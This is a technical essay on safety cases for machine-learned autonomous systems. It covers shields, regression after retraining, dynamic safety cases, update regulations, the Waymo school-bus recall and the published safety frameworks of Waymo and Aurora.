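  - Strategy S1: argue over the ways the system can reconfigure itself.
    - Goal G2: It is in a safe configuration. (No support yet)
    - Goal G3: It can change its behaviour safely. (No support yet)
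    - Goal G4: If it can't, it can move safely to a fail-safe state. (No support yet)
    - Goal G5: It has a fail-safe state. (No support yet)

G3 is the hardest goal because the author has to show that further learning will introduce no new hazards. Bragg and Habli also warn that tight limits on learning may stop a system from discovering the safest behaviour. They suggest letting the system learn in simulation, where mistakes harm nobody. The delivery vehicle's policy stops learning before deployment, so its safety case needs G3 only when the developers retrain the policy. The other goals still apply.

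Two recent tests in space provide some evidence for G4 and G5. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that flew a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide inside the space station in May 2025. It completed seven of eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. During the first attempt to dock, the robot's position error exceeded a preset threshold, so its error detection switched control to the ordinary controller, which held the robot still. An operator then started another attempt, which succeeded.

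The fallback worked the one time it was needed, but that shows with 95% confidence only that it works at least 5% of the time. Chapin and colleagues suspect that the robot had misjudged its position. Since they replaced only the controller, the fallback depends on the same position estimate. A larger error in that estimate could have caused the policy, the error detection and the fallback to fail together.

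The satellite controller in *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) has a simpler fallback. The team trained it entirely in simulation, varying the satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15% to allow for errors in the model, then used it to turn a 4.2-kilogram satellite in orbit. A "Safety Cage" switches the learned controller off if telemetry exceeds preset limits, and no experiment lasts longer than 15 minutes. A small satellite can safely idle, but a drone over a forest has no equivalent safe state, so its developer would need much more evidence for G5.

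*Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) presents a safety case for a policy that drives a small model car through a four-way junction without traffic lights. The policy already existed, so the case uses only the AMLAS stages on scoping, requirements and deployment. It includes no argument about training and no independent verification, and its claims about operation depend on the original developers' results in four scenarios. It requires the car to avoid collisions at least 96% of the time, which would allow a collision in one of every 25 crossings.

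York researchers are also preparing a policy for a robot arm that would handle radioactive material in sealed gloveboxes. *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) reports that the team has derived safety requirements for the policy, such as keeping the glovebox intact. The team planned to use the accuracy of the simulator's physics as evidence, but had not yet applied AMLAS in full.

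### Shields and proofs

A shield checks every action that the policy proposes and replaces unsafe ones. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, describe one for a planned flight test in which a learned autopilot would join another aircraft in formation. Engineers define a function h that is at least zero in safe states. The shield then issues the command u closest to the policy's command, u_des:

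minimise ‖u_des − u‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here x is the state and ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the command u. The function α increases with h and is zero at h = 0, so h can fall quickly well inside the safe region but cannot fall at the edge.

The most important choice is h, the function that determines which states count as safe. Suppose a robot is d metres from a wall, moves towards it at v metres per second and can brake at 2 m/s². With h = d, the robot would count as safe when it is 1 metre from the wall and moving at 4 metres per second, although it needs 4 metres to stop. The right choice is h = d − v²/4, which subtracts the stopping distance and so excludes every state from which a collision is unavoidable. When a system has several limits, such as staying inside a boundary and avoiding another aircraft, the engineers must also show that there is always a permitted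 command that satisfies all of them at once.

A shield supports the claim that the machine stays out of the specified unsafe states whatever the policy commands. For this claim, the author needs evidence about the equations of motion, h, the sensors and the shield's software, but not about the network. Senczyszyn and colleagues point out that shields cope badly with hazards nobody anticipated.

Developers can also use a shield during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a simulation in which a car learned to drive around a block. With the shield, the car learned faster and never hit a wall, while an unshielded car was still crashing at the end. The shielded car received no penalty when the shield corrected it, so training did little to teach its policy to avoid walls without the shield. A safety case for such a system shouldn't count the policy and the shield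 as two independent protections.

A similar filter has flown on a modified F-16. According to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), it completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the safety limits. The filter was acting on a human pilot's commands, but the result is still relevant to learned policies because the filter's task doesn't depend on who issues the commands. However, a policy might switch between extreme commands faster than any pilot, so the developer would have to test the filter against such switching.

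Proofs about a trained policy support different claims, depending on what the engineers prove:

| Evidence | Claim it can support | What the author still has to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking of an estimated Markov chain | In the chain, the probability of a hazard is below the limit | The chain represents the policy and its surroundings, and its probabilities are accurate enough |
| Proof about the policy network | The network issues only safe commands in every state in a stated set | The "safe" commands prevent the hazard, and the sensors report the state correctly |
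| Proof about the shield | The machine stays in the safe region whatever the network commands | The region excludes the hazard, and the equations match the machine |

None of these proofs would show that the delivery vehicle arrives. A shield could keep the vehicle away from the obstacle by stopping it until it ran out of energy. The team would have to retest the arrival rate with the shield on, because each intervention takes the vehicle into states that the policy would not have reached by itself.

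## Keeping the argument valid after retraining and software updates

Developers often change systems in service by retraining networks, fixing faults or replacing sensors. After each change, as after adding a shield to the delivery vehicle, they have to decide what to redo. The SACE guidance stops at deployment, so safety case authors have to look elsewhere for help with that decision.

### Why a retrained network is a new component

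When a programmer changes one line of a speed limiter, a reviewer can trace which requirements the line affects and recheck only those. Retraining, by contrast, can change every weight in a network. Even if engineers add only foggy pictures of stop signs, the new network may classify a clear picture of a speed sign differently, and nobody can tell from the weights which classifications have changed. The training data also stand in for a specification, so changing the data changes the specification. Earlier test results, proofs and saliency maps describe the old network, so the safety argument should state the network version as context.

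### 300 repairs and 200 new errors

Suppose the old network gets 500 of 10,000 test cases wrong and the retrained one gets 400 wrong. Accuracy rises from 95% to 96%. The case-by-case comparison looks like this:

| | New network right | New network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old network right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old network wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

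The average shows only a net reduction of 100 errors, which combines 300 repairs with 200 new errors. Half of the new network's errors are ones the old network did not make.

Researchers call a newly wrong case a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong, which in this example is 200 in 9,500, or 2.1%. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) calculates the change in accuracy by subtracting the repair rate from the negative flip rate. This works only if both rates are shares of the whole test set, which here are 3% for repairs and 2% for negative flips. A safety case should state which denominator it uses.

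The new errors may also be concentrated where they do the most harm. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 cases are stop signs in fog. The old network missed 50 of them. The new one finds 20 of those 50 but misses 120 others, for a total of 150. On the remaining 9,500 cases, errors drop from 450 to 250. Total errors therefore drop from 500 to 400, even though the miss rate in fog rises from 10% to 30%.

A regression check has to compare the old and new networks case by case and report each hazardous condition separately. The new network must stay within the limit for each condition, and a person should examine the cases it newly gets wrong. Some new errors are unavoidable, because training the same network twice from different random starting weights also changes which cases it gets wrong. The team should measure how often this happens before attributing new errors to the new data. The team also needs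 test cases that the developers have not seen. Past failures are worth retesting, but developers usually add them to the training data, so the network may pass only because it has memorised them.

Training can reduce negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method by Xie and colleagues that sets a cap on the negative flip rate and approximates it by training the new model partly to imitate the old one. The approximation doesn't guarantee that the cap will hold on new inputs, and imitation can also preserve old mistakes. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) locates most flips near decision boundaries, where the correct label barely outscores another. Engineers could check such cases first, but would still need to check others. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*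 found no signal that predicts in every setting which inputs a language model will get worse on after an update.

### Tracing a change through the argument

Impact analysis starts with a list of what changed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) includes some changes that are easy to overlook, such as recalibrated sensors, new payloads, different users and newly discovered hazards. Engineers mark the evidence that each change affects, follow the links up to the claims it supports, and then decide what to redo. A method by Kokaly and colleagues, described in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025), labels every element "reuse", "recheck" or "revise".

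When a stop-sign detector is retrained, engineers mark for review the training data, the test results and every claim that depends on them, up to the top claim. They may not need to recheck all of these. If the new detector misses 0.4% of signs and the limit is 0.5%, the claim supported by the test result still holds and they can stop there. If it misses 0.6%, they have to go back to the fault tree and make up the extra 0.1 percentage points elsewhere, for instance in the map. A change in context affects the claims below it instead. If an update lets the car drive at night, the engineers must recheck every claim beneath the operational design domain, even if the network is the same.

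The analysis can follow only recorded links. A missing link is worse than a false alarm because it produces no alarm to inspect. A person also still has to judge what a marked link means. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* notes that a method by Annable and colleagues needs manual inspection to remove false alarms.

For a retrained network that does the same job in the same places, the evidence usually fares like this:

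| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and system requirements | Survive, unless the update adds a capability or a new place |
| Labelled images | Survive, but verification needs fresh ones if developers have learned from the old results |
| Test results, proofs and explanations of the network | Lost, because they concern the old weights |
| Closed-loop proofs that assume a contract | Survive if the new network keeps the contract |
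| Proofs about a shield | Survive, because they hold whatever the network commands |
| Validation of a simulator's vehicle model | Survives |
| A monitor's catch rate | Needs a new measurement, because the team measured it on the old network's failures |
| Miles driven on older software | Lost as a failure record, but useful as recordings |

The last row follows from a bound like the one for paired simulator runs:

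new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of cases that are newly wrong

Suppose the old detector recognized all 30,000 stop signs it passed, which puts an upper bound of 0.01% on its miss rate. The team then runs the new detector on recordings of 3,000 of those approaches and finds no new misses, which bounds the rate of new misses at 0.1%. Adding the two gives a bound of about 0.11% for the new detector, so the old record has contributed almost nothing. But if the team replays all 30,000 recordings through the new detector without a miss, it recovers the 0.01% bound with little effort. Replay works much less well for planning software, because a recording stops being valid as soon as the new software steers differently.

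*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference to combine evidence from before a change with weighted evidence from after it, aiming to avoid either fully trusting or discarding the earlier mileage. It studies the move from autumn and winter to spring and summer in one city. This change does not alter the car's software, so a developer who applied the method to a retrained network would need a separate argument that the two versions behave alike.

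### Testing assumptions in service

Denney, Pai and Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, in which the team keeps recalculating its confidence in the argument while the system operates. The usual tool is a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold that is tied to one claim or assumption. The stop-sign budget, for example, assumed that the map lacks 10% of signs. An indicator could measure what share of the signs found by the camera are missing from the map. If that share reaches 15%, the camera can miss at most 2.7% of signs, instead of 4%, to stay within the budget. The team can learn this before any car runs a stop sign.

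*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) holds that an automated vehicle's safety argument should never be invalid after deployment, and that indicator violations should prompt revisions. For revisions to come in time, each indicator must cross its threshold well before the claim it monitors becomes false.

Denney and Pai worked through an example of an aircraft that taxis by itself. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), their approach updates prior probabilities with counts from operation, then carries the new probabilities through the system's safeguards to reassess the risk.

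In an invented example, an aircraft strayed too far from the centreline once in 1,000 test runs, and a monitor fails to stop it in 1 of every 100 such cases. The chance of leaving the taxiway is then 1 in 100,000 runs, and the limit is 2 in 100,000. The next 1,000 runs, in service, include six deviations. Pooling all the runs gives 7 deviations in 2,000, which raises the estimated risk to 3.5 in 100,000 and breaks the limit. If the earlier record had been 10 deviations in 10,000 runs, the pooled risk would be only about 1.5 in 100,000, within the limit, although the estimate from the recent runs alone would be 6 in 100,000. A long good record can therefore hide a deterioration. After retraining, the old counts describe a different network, so the team should give them much less weight.

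### What engineers have automated

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a partly automated framework that combines design-time proofs, monitoring in operation and updates to the argument as the system evolves. When a change reopens a goal, the framework assigns it a cost and a plan for redoing the proof, simulation or review.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of controls for machine learning in use. Some of the release systems in these studies automatically block an update if the model misses a safety threshold or has no verifiable record of its origin. Most of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, and few tested them in realistic operation or over long periods. The studies rarely linked warnings from running systems to the evidence used for approval.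 The reviewers often disagreed about which studies qualified (agreement score 0.28, where 1 is perfect), so another team might have chosen a different set. Lee and colleagues expect the volume of live evidence, the effort of revising arguments and the lack of common standards to hold back dynamic safety cases.

### Rules for updates

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires carmakers to run a software update management system, which the approval authority audits. For each update, the manufacturer must identify the systems it affects, including those that depend on the updated one, and assess whether it changes anything that the vehicle's approval covers. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority. The regulation governs the process and sets no performance test for a retrained network, so a manufacturer could follow it and still release one whose misses in fog had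 tripled.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended modifications, the protocol for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised it, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For the stop-sign detector, such a plan might permit retraining on more foggy images if, on fresh data, the new version meets the miss limit in every listed condition. The advantage is that the manufacturer sets the pass mark before seeing the results. However, if the plan misses an effect, a change can do harm in a part of the system that the protocol doesn't test.

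Newer rules for driverless vehicles continue oversight after the vehicles enter service. The UN's Regulation No. 185 combines a safety case with a safety management system and in-service monitoring. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes a company responsible for how its authorised vehicles drive and lets the government suspend or withdraw their authorisation. In the United States, a robotaxi company can install an update without prior federal approval, and the regulator intervenes afterwards.

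### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 robotaxis because the vehicles could stop for such a bus and then drive on too early. Waymo describes the recall in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator.

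Waymo's software already had features to keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 the company released a version with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. The new predictions could lead one of these older features to classify a waiting car as blocking the bus and move the car on, which was dangerous. An impact analysis would have caught this only if somebody had recorded that the feature depended on the predictions.

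Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), but those miles could not have revealed a fault that first appeared in August. Monitoring in service recorded the first known event caused by the fault on 22 September, and a rising rate of such events led engineers to the cause in October. The last car received the fix on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault.

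KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reported that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the update had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect. But the school district in Austin, Texas, kept recording violations. It had counted 20 by 5 December, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, and 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In early December the district had lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, and two or three more violations followed. Even 100 clean approaches in a car park would only put an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, and a car park lacks the traffic around a real bus stop.

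At least one later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by American accident investigators, describes an incident on 12 January. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November update could have worked as intended without preventing this. Evidence for the update supported the claim "The car no longer moves off to avoid blocking the bus", but addressing the hazard required the broader claim "The car stays stopped until the bus has finished loading", with a separate goal for remote workers' mistakes.

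On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. That doesn't show that the update was useless, because the fault had been widespread for only about two months before the fix, and nobody can compare incident rates before and after it without the number of encounters. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That period includes the summer holidays, and citations depend on somebody recording the violation. Austin has cameras on all 519 buses, but the first event that Waymo found led to no citation.

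The comparison with human drivers is missing the same data. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, but calculating a rate also requires the number of times drivers encountered a stopped bus. NHTSA had demanded the right data from Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025): the number of encounters for each car, the software version in every incident, and the role of remote workers.

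The fleet encounters enough school buses to test the broader claim. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Peña's estimate of thousands of encounters a week. At 3,000 a week, ten weeks without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars fail in fewer than one encounter in 10,000, provided that Waymo detects every failure and the encounters are independent.

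Until then, a developer can narrow the operating domain to conditions where the evidence still supports the claim. Austin had demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during school travel hours. Waymo declined because it considered its fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). When problems arose with closed construction zones in 2026, however, Waymo restricted motorway driving while it looked for the causes. It began updating the cars on 16 June and returned to motorways from 25 June, according to NHTSA (2026). Nine days left little time to gather evidence that the fix worked on real roads, and the November incident in a construction zone followed.

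## Safety cases published by autonomous vehicle developers

Outsiders can rarely check decisions like Waymo's return to motorways, because developers keep most of their safety cases private. They usually publish a framework, which sets out the claims and how they support one another. A safety case applies the framework to one vehicle, use and operating domain, with evidence for every claim. Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, plans to build many cases from one framework. Its *Welcome to Safety Case 101* (2022) gives the example of separate cases for lorries and passenger cars, and for a Dallas to Houston freight route and a city.

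Waymo has published its method, its release criteria and several studies that serve as evidence. Aurora has published the upper levels of its claims and a report on its lorries. Neither has released a complete case like the one published for SMIRK, a simulated system.

Developers also disagree about how much evidence is enough. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for readiness. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of people who test these systems at several companies, found no single criterion for ending a phase of testing. One participant described staged releases with mileage targets, and another stressed how hard it is to say how many road miles show that a system is mature.

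### UL 4600 in brief

The American standard UL 4600, on the safety of autonomous products, defines a safety case in the same words as the York guidance. According to Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, it gives developers a common minimum list of topics but leaves the format and structure of the argument to them. The topics include towing, recharging and maintenance as well as driving, and the standard repeatedly suggests that safety case authors state the limits of their arguments.

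UL 4600 defines "acceptable" by the level of risk set in the safety case. Conforming to the standard therefore shows that a developer has dealt with the topics it lists, but readers still have to judge whether that level of risk is low enough.

### How Waymo builds its argument

Favarò and most of her co-authors work at Waymo, and they call their 2023 paper "a methods paper, not a results paper". The top claim of Waymo's case is absence of unreasonable risk. Car industry standards define a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context according to society's moral concepts. American law uses a similar idea to define vehicle safety.

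Waymo's paper divides hazards into three kinds. Architectural hazards come from the design of the platform, such as a blind spot caused by a sensor's position. Behavioural hazards come from the driving, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running the service, such as a malicious person getting into the car. The claims cover Waymo's whole ride-hailing service, including its remote assistance staff.

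For each kind of hazard, Waymo needs criteria for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. To check that its criteria for driving behaviour leave no gaps, it places each of them on a map with five dimensions:

- how severe the harm could be;
- whether the car starts a conflict or responds to somebody else's surprising move;
- whether the criterion concerns obeying rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions;
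- whether the car is working normally or with a fault;
- whether the criterion judges single events or overall rates.

Waymo's collision avoidance tests put the car in conflicts that other road users start and compare it with a model of a sober driver who is watching the conflict. The tests cover how a car with no faults avoids these collisions, and leave conflicts that the car itself starts to other methods.

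Each criterion then gets an argument of the same form:

- Claim: {Criterion} is an explicit test of predicted driverless performance in {part of the map}, in {context}.
  - Subclaim: The criterion is reasonable.
  - Subclaim: {Method} gives credible evidence that the service meets the criterion.

Waymo writes these arguments in tables instead of GSN. For each argument, the authors have to record the evidence, the limitations and their reasons for rejecting the alternatives, so the case always has a place for defeaters. The authors are independent of the people who run the tests, but all the reviewers that Favarò and colleagues describe work for Waymo.

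Waymo builds its safety argument up from the methods it already uses. Favarò and colleagues say this keeps the case true to actual practice. It also means that a hazard none of the methods addresses will be found only if somebody notices the gap in the map of methods to hazards, so an assessor should examine that map closely.

### Twelve criteria and a release decision

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that form the branches of Waymo's case. Six concern only driving behaviour:

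- collision avoidance;
- predicted collision rates;
- improper stops and strandings;
- traffic rules;
- behaviour around pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users;
- situations with a high potential for injury.

The other six, which also cover the vehicle's design or the running of the service, are system safety analysis, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, review of reported bugs, risk management and monitoring in the field. Several are based on whether staff have completed a process properly rather than on how the car performs.

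Waymo predicts collision rates by combining real collisions with simulations of how near misses might have ended, then compares the rates at each level of severity with an adjusted rate for human drivers. To assess collision avoidance, it scores the car against the model driver across groups of scenarios. If the car does better than the model driver in 30 of a group's 100 scenarios and worse in 10, the net score favours the car, even though the 10 may include crashes that an attentive person would have avoided. The separate review of high-injury situations should catch the worst of these.

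A reader can't tell whether such a result would pass, because the paper gives no targets. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators first have to agree on which measures to use. This is a fair reason not to propose an industry-wide target, but it doesn't explain why a company should withhold its own. Waymo has described in other papers how it sets some targets.

At each release, the owner of each method writes a report on the new version. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether and how to release the version. The board can exclude a condition such as dense fog from the operating domain, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage, or allow more miles in one city than another. A mileage cap is useful when the evidence is limited. If tests can only rule out a rate above one serious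 crash per million miles, a limit of 200,000 miles before the next review keeps the expected number of serious crashes at or below 0.2.

The board weighs the criteria by judgement, with no formal priority among them, because Waymo considers a single numerical total of all the risks unachievable at present. A single event has blocked a deployment in the past. Two careful boards could reach different decisions from the same twelve reports, and the published criteria would not be enough to determine which was right.

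Waymo's safety case is also less directly about the car than the SACE pattern is. In it, Waymo mainly argues that its process, applied consistently, will keep every release acceptably safe. This argument can still hold after a software update that would invalidate test results for a particular network, but each unsafe release is evidence against the process. If the August 2025 release behind the school-bus recall passed this review, that is a defeater for the general argument, and fixing the one fault does not resolve it.

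### The audit of Waymo's process

In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme over several months. The auditors read Waymo's policies, which cover everything from how to write claims to how to manage the whole process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed these policies. Waymo reports that the programme met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases, and the best practice of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group.

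The audit supports the claim that Waymo manages its safety case in an orderly way. The audit's stated scope was the processes, so it is weak evidence for any particular claim about the cars.

TÜV SÜD also audited the remote assistance programme, including a visit of several days, and found that it followed the AVSC's practice for such work. The remote worker's mistaken answer about the school bus came about two months after the announcement. The mistake shows why the safety case needs a measured rate of such mistakes as well as a certificate for the training and procedures, though one mistake doesn't show that the audit was wrong.

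### Aurora's claims

The top claim of Aurora's framework is "Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Five goals support it, shortened here:

- G1, Proficient: The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation.
- G2, Fail-Safe: It is acceptably safe when there are faults and failures.
- G3, Continuously Improving: Aurora evaluates and resolves every identified safety issue that poses an unreasonable risk.
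- G4, Resilient: The vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- G5, Trustworthy: The self-driving enterprise is trustworthy.

Aurora shares only the top four levels of claims, last updated in January 2023, and not the evidence below them. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) divides this evidence into product evidence, such as test results, and process evidence, such as audits showing that staff produced those results properly. In GSN, much of the process evidence would belong at assurance claim points.

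G5 covers safety culture, outside review and public engagement. The first two affect how far a reader can trust the evidence, so they belong in the argument. Public engagement may make people more willing to accept the lorries, but it doesn't make the lorries safer.

Aurora makes each safety case by selecting the claims that apply. Aurora (2022) counted about 200 for driving on public roads with a human operator on board, almost 500 without one, and about 550 when customers own and run the vehicles. The increase from 200 to 500 suggests how much of the safety argument depends on the operator. If a sensor fails, for example, an operator can stop the lorry. Without one, Aurora has to show that the lorry can stop safely by itself. Some claims no longer apply without an operator, such as the claim that only qualified operators have access to the keys.

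A team is responsible for each claim and gathers the evidence, which Aurora then assesses. A Safety Review Board of senior leaders and executives can approve, restrict or postpone the operation.

Aurora began regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, after closing its safety case for them. When it announced the launch, its lorries had driven just over 1,200 miles without a driver. Even with no failures, that distance would only show, by the 3/n bound, that failures happen less than once in 400 miles. The decision to launch therefore had to rest almost entirely on other evidence, such as simulation, track tests and miles driven with an operator on board.

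Aurora published a 75-page account of its approach before its driverless truck launch, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut*. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) follows the five principles and includes chapters on testing, redundancy, fault detection and cybersecurity.

### The Edge Case review

In June 2026 the engineering firm Edge Case announced that it had spent three months reviewing Aurora's safety case. It examined the structure of the whole case but only a sample of the claims, and compared them with NHTSA's safety elements, UL 4600, the functional safety standard ISO 26262 and the AVSC's practice, among others. It concluded that the case was "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

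This went further than an audit of procedures, because the reviewers compared claims with their evidence. But the announcement states that Edge Case confirmed that Aurora's claims "are backed by hard facts", and a sample cannot establish that for all of them. If the driverless case had 500 claims and the reviewers checked 60 at random without finding a fault, as many as 22 of the 500 could still lack proper support, with 95% confidence. Trucknews' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* calls the sample representative, while the announcement says only that Edge Case chose it independently. Reviewers who check the claims they distrust will find more faults than a random sample would, but this calculation requires a random sample.

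The announcement does not include the sample size or any weakness that Aurora had to correct. A review that found nothing to correct in several hundred claims would be surprising, and a list of corrections would have made the favourable verdict more convincing.

Aurora commissioned the review, and its chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. The companies say he had no part in choosing the project and did not review or influence the report. Companies ordinarily pay for their own audits, but a seat on the auditor's board is a closer tie, because directors oversee the managers whose staff write the report. Before relying on the review, an assessor should ask who signed it off and whether anyone outside both companies has seen the findings.

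### What the frameworks do with learned components

Neither framework has a top-level branch for machine learning. The companies address it mainly through system design, so the safety case can include evidence other than the network's driving record.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model that engineers can train end to end. The model's parts exchange learned signals, and it also produces a compact description of objects, their attributes and the road layout. Waymo uses this description to check safety while the car drives, so the checks depend on its accuracy. If the model misses a pedestrian in both the description and its plan, a check that compares the two will find no conflict. The safety case therefore needs evidence about how often errors in the description and the plan coincide, as it would for two redundant detectors.

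Aurora uses what it calls "Verifiable AI", which requires its driving software to follow fixed rules, or invariants, taken from sources such as the Texas traffic code. Aurora concedes that the code doesn't settle questions of judgement, such as how quickly to slow down when another vehicle cuts in. A rule about red lights also helps only if the lorry detects the light. The rules can therefore support claims that the lorry chooses lawful actions when it perceives the situation correctly, but other claims need test results.

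| | Waymo | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The service poses no unreasonable risk | The vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads |
| Main divisions | Three kinds of hazard and twelve release criteria | Five principles |
| Learned components | Structured outputs that allow checks while driving | Fixed rules that the driving software must obey |
| Argument released | Form of the claims, and criteria without targets | Top four levels of claims |
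| Evidence released | Studies of crash records, collision avoidance tests and benchmarks | General account of design and testing |
| Outside review | TÜV SÜD, 2025: management of the case | Edge Case, 2026: whole structure and a sample of claims |

Aurora doubts that any system sold as "end-to-end" will remain so in practice. If a developer did rely on a single network, with no inspectable description and no separate rules, its safety case would depend on tests of the whole driving task, where the mileage needed to assess rare crashes is greatest. Wayve, a British company that builds its system around one end-to-end model, is among the companies planning London trials in 2026, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

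### Cruise

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had also published reports on how it managed safety. In 2023 it compared the crashes in its first million driverless miles with those of human drivers. It had not released a complete safety case.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked and hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

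In January 2024, Cruise published two investigations it had commissioned. The engineering firm Exponent found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of staying where it was. A safety case has to show that a fallback is safe in every state that can trigger it. Pulling over is sensible after many faults, but it was not safe with a person under the car.

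The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise had dealt with the authorities and criticised its poor leadership, errors of judgement and "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Claims about a company's conduct, such as those under Aurora's G5, matter because every other claim in a safety case depends on the developer reporting its failures honestly.

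### Other developers

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the framework that BMW used to develop and release its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away from the road. This narrow domain makes the safety argument much easier to make than a robotaxi's. The authors say they chose the numbers in their examples for clarity, not realism, so the paper shows readers the method but not how safe the system is.

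Torc, another developer of self-driving lorries, wants its ordinary software development to produce the evidence, so that test results and links to requirements accumulate automatically. It has hired a third party to assess the framework, the argument and the evidence for each claim. If completed at that scope, the review would cover more than Edge Case's sample.

Gatik, which builds self-driving lorries, has announced its own framework for assessing its safety case. The robotaxi developer Motional describes its own safety work in its *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (2026).

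### What regulators require

Under the United Nations' approach to automated driving, the manufacturer first uses its safety case to decide whether the system is ready. According to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), the manufacturer then gives the case to the type-approval authority, which decides whether the system meets the legal requirements. Authorities may also publish accepted ways of showing compliance, but a manufacturer can propose a different one, which leaves room for new kinds of evidence about learned components.

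UN Regulation No. 185 will make a safety case part of approval in the countries that apply it, but it is not yet in force. Older rules already require related evidence. Both UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, and the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) finds that only the EU rules tie the acceptance criteria to the system's operating domain. Without that link, a car restricted to dry motorways could appear safer than human drivers across all roads while being less safe than human drivers on dry motorways.

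In the United States, Waymo proposed in 2021 that manufacturers should begin by certifying their own safety cases. This would give every developer a reason to write one, but no regulator would have to assess it first. California regulates autonomous vehicles through permits. Its DMV approved a wider operating domain for Waymo on 21 November 2025, and Waymo then asked the state's utilities commission to approve an updated Passenger Safety Plan.

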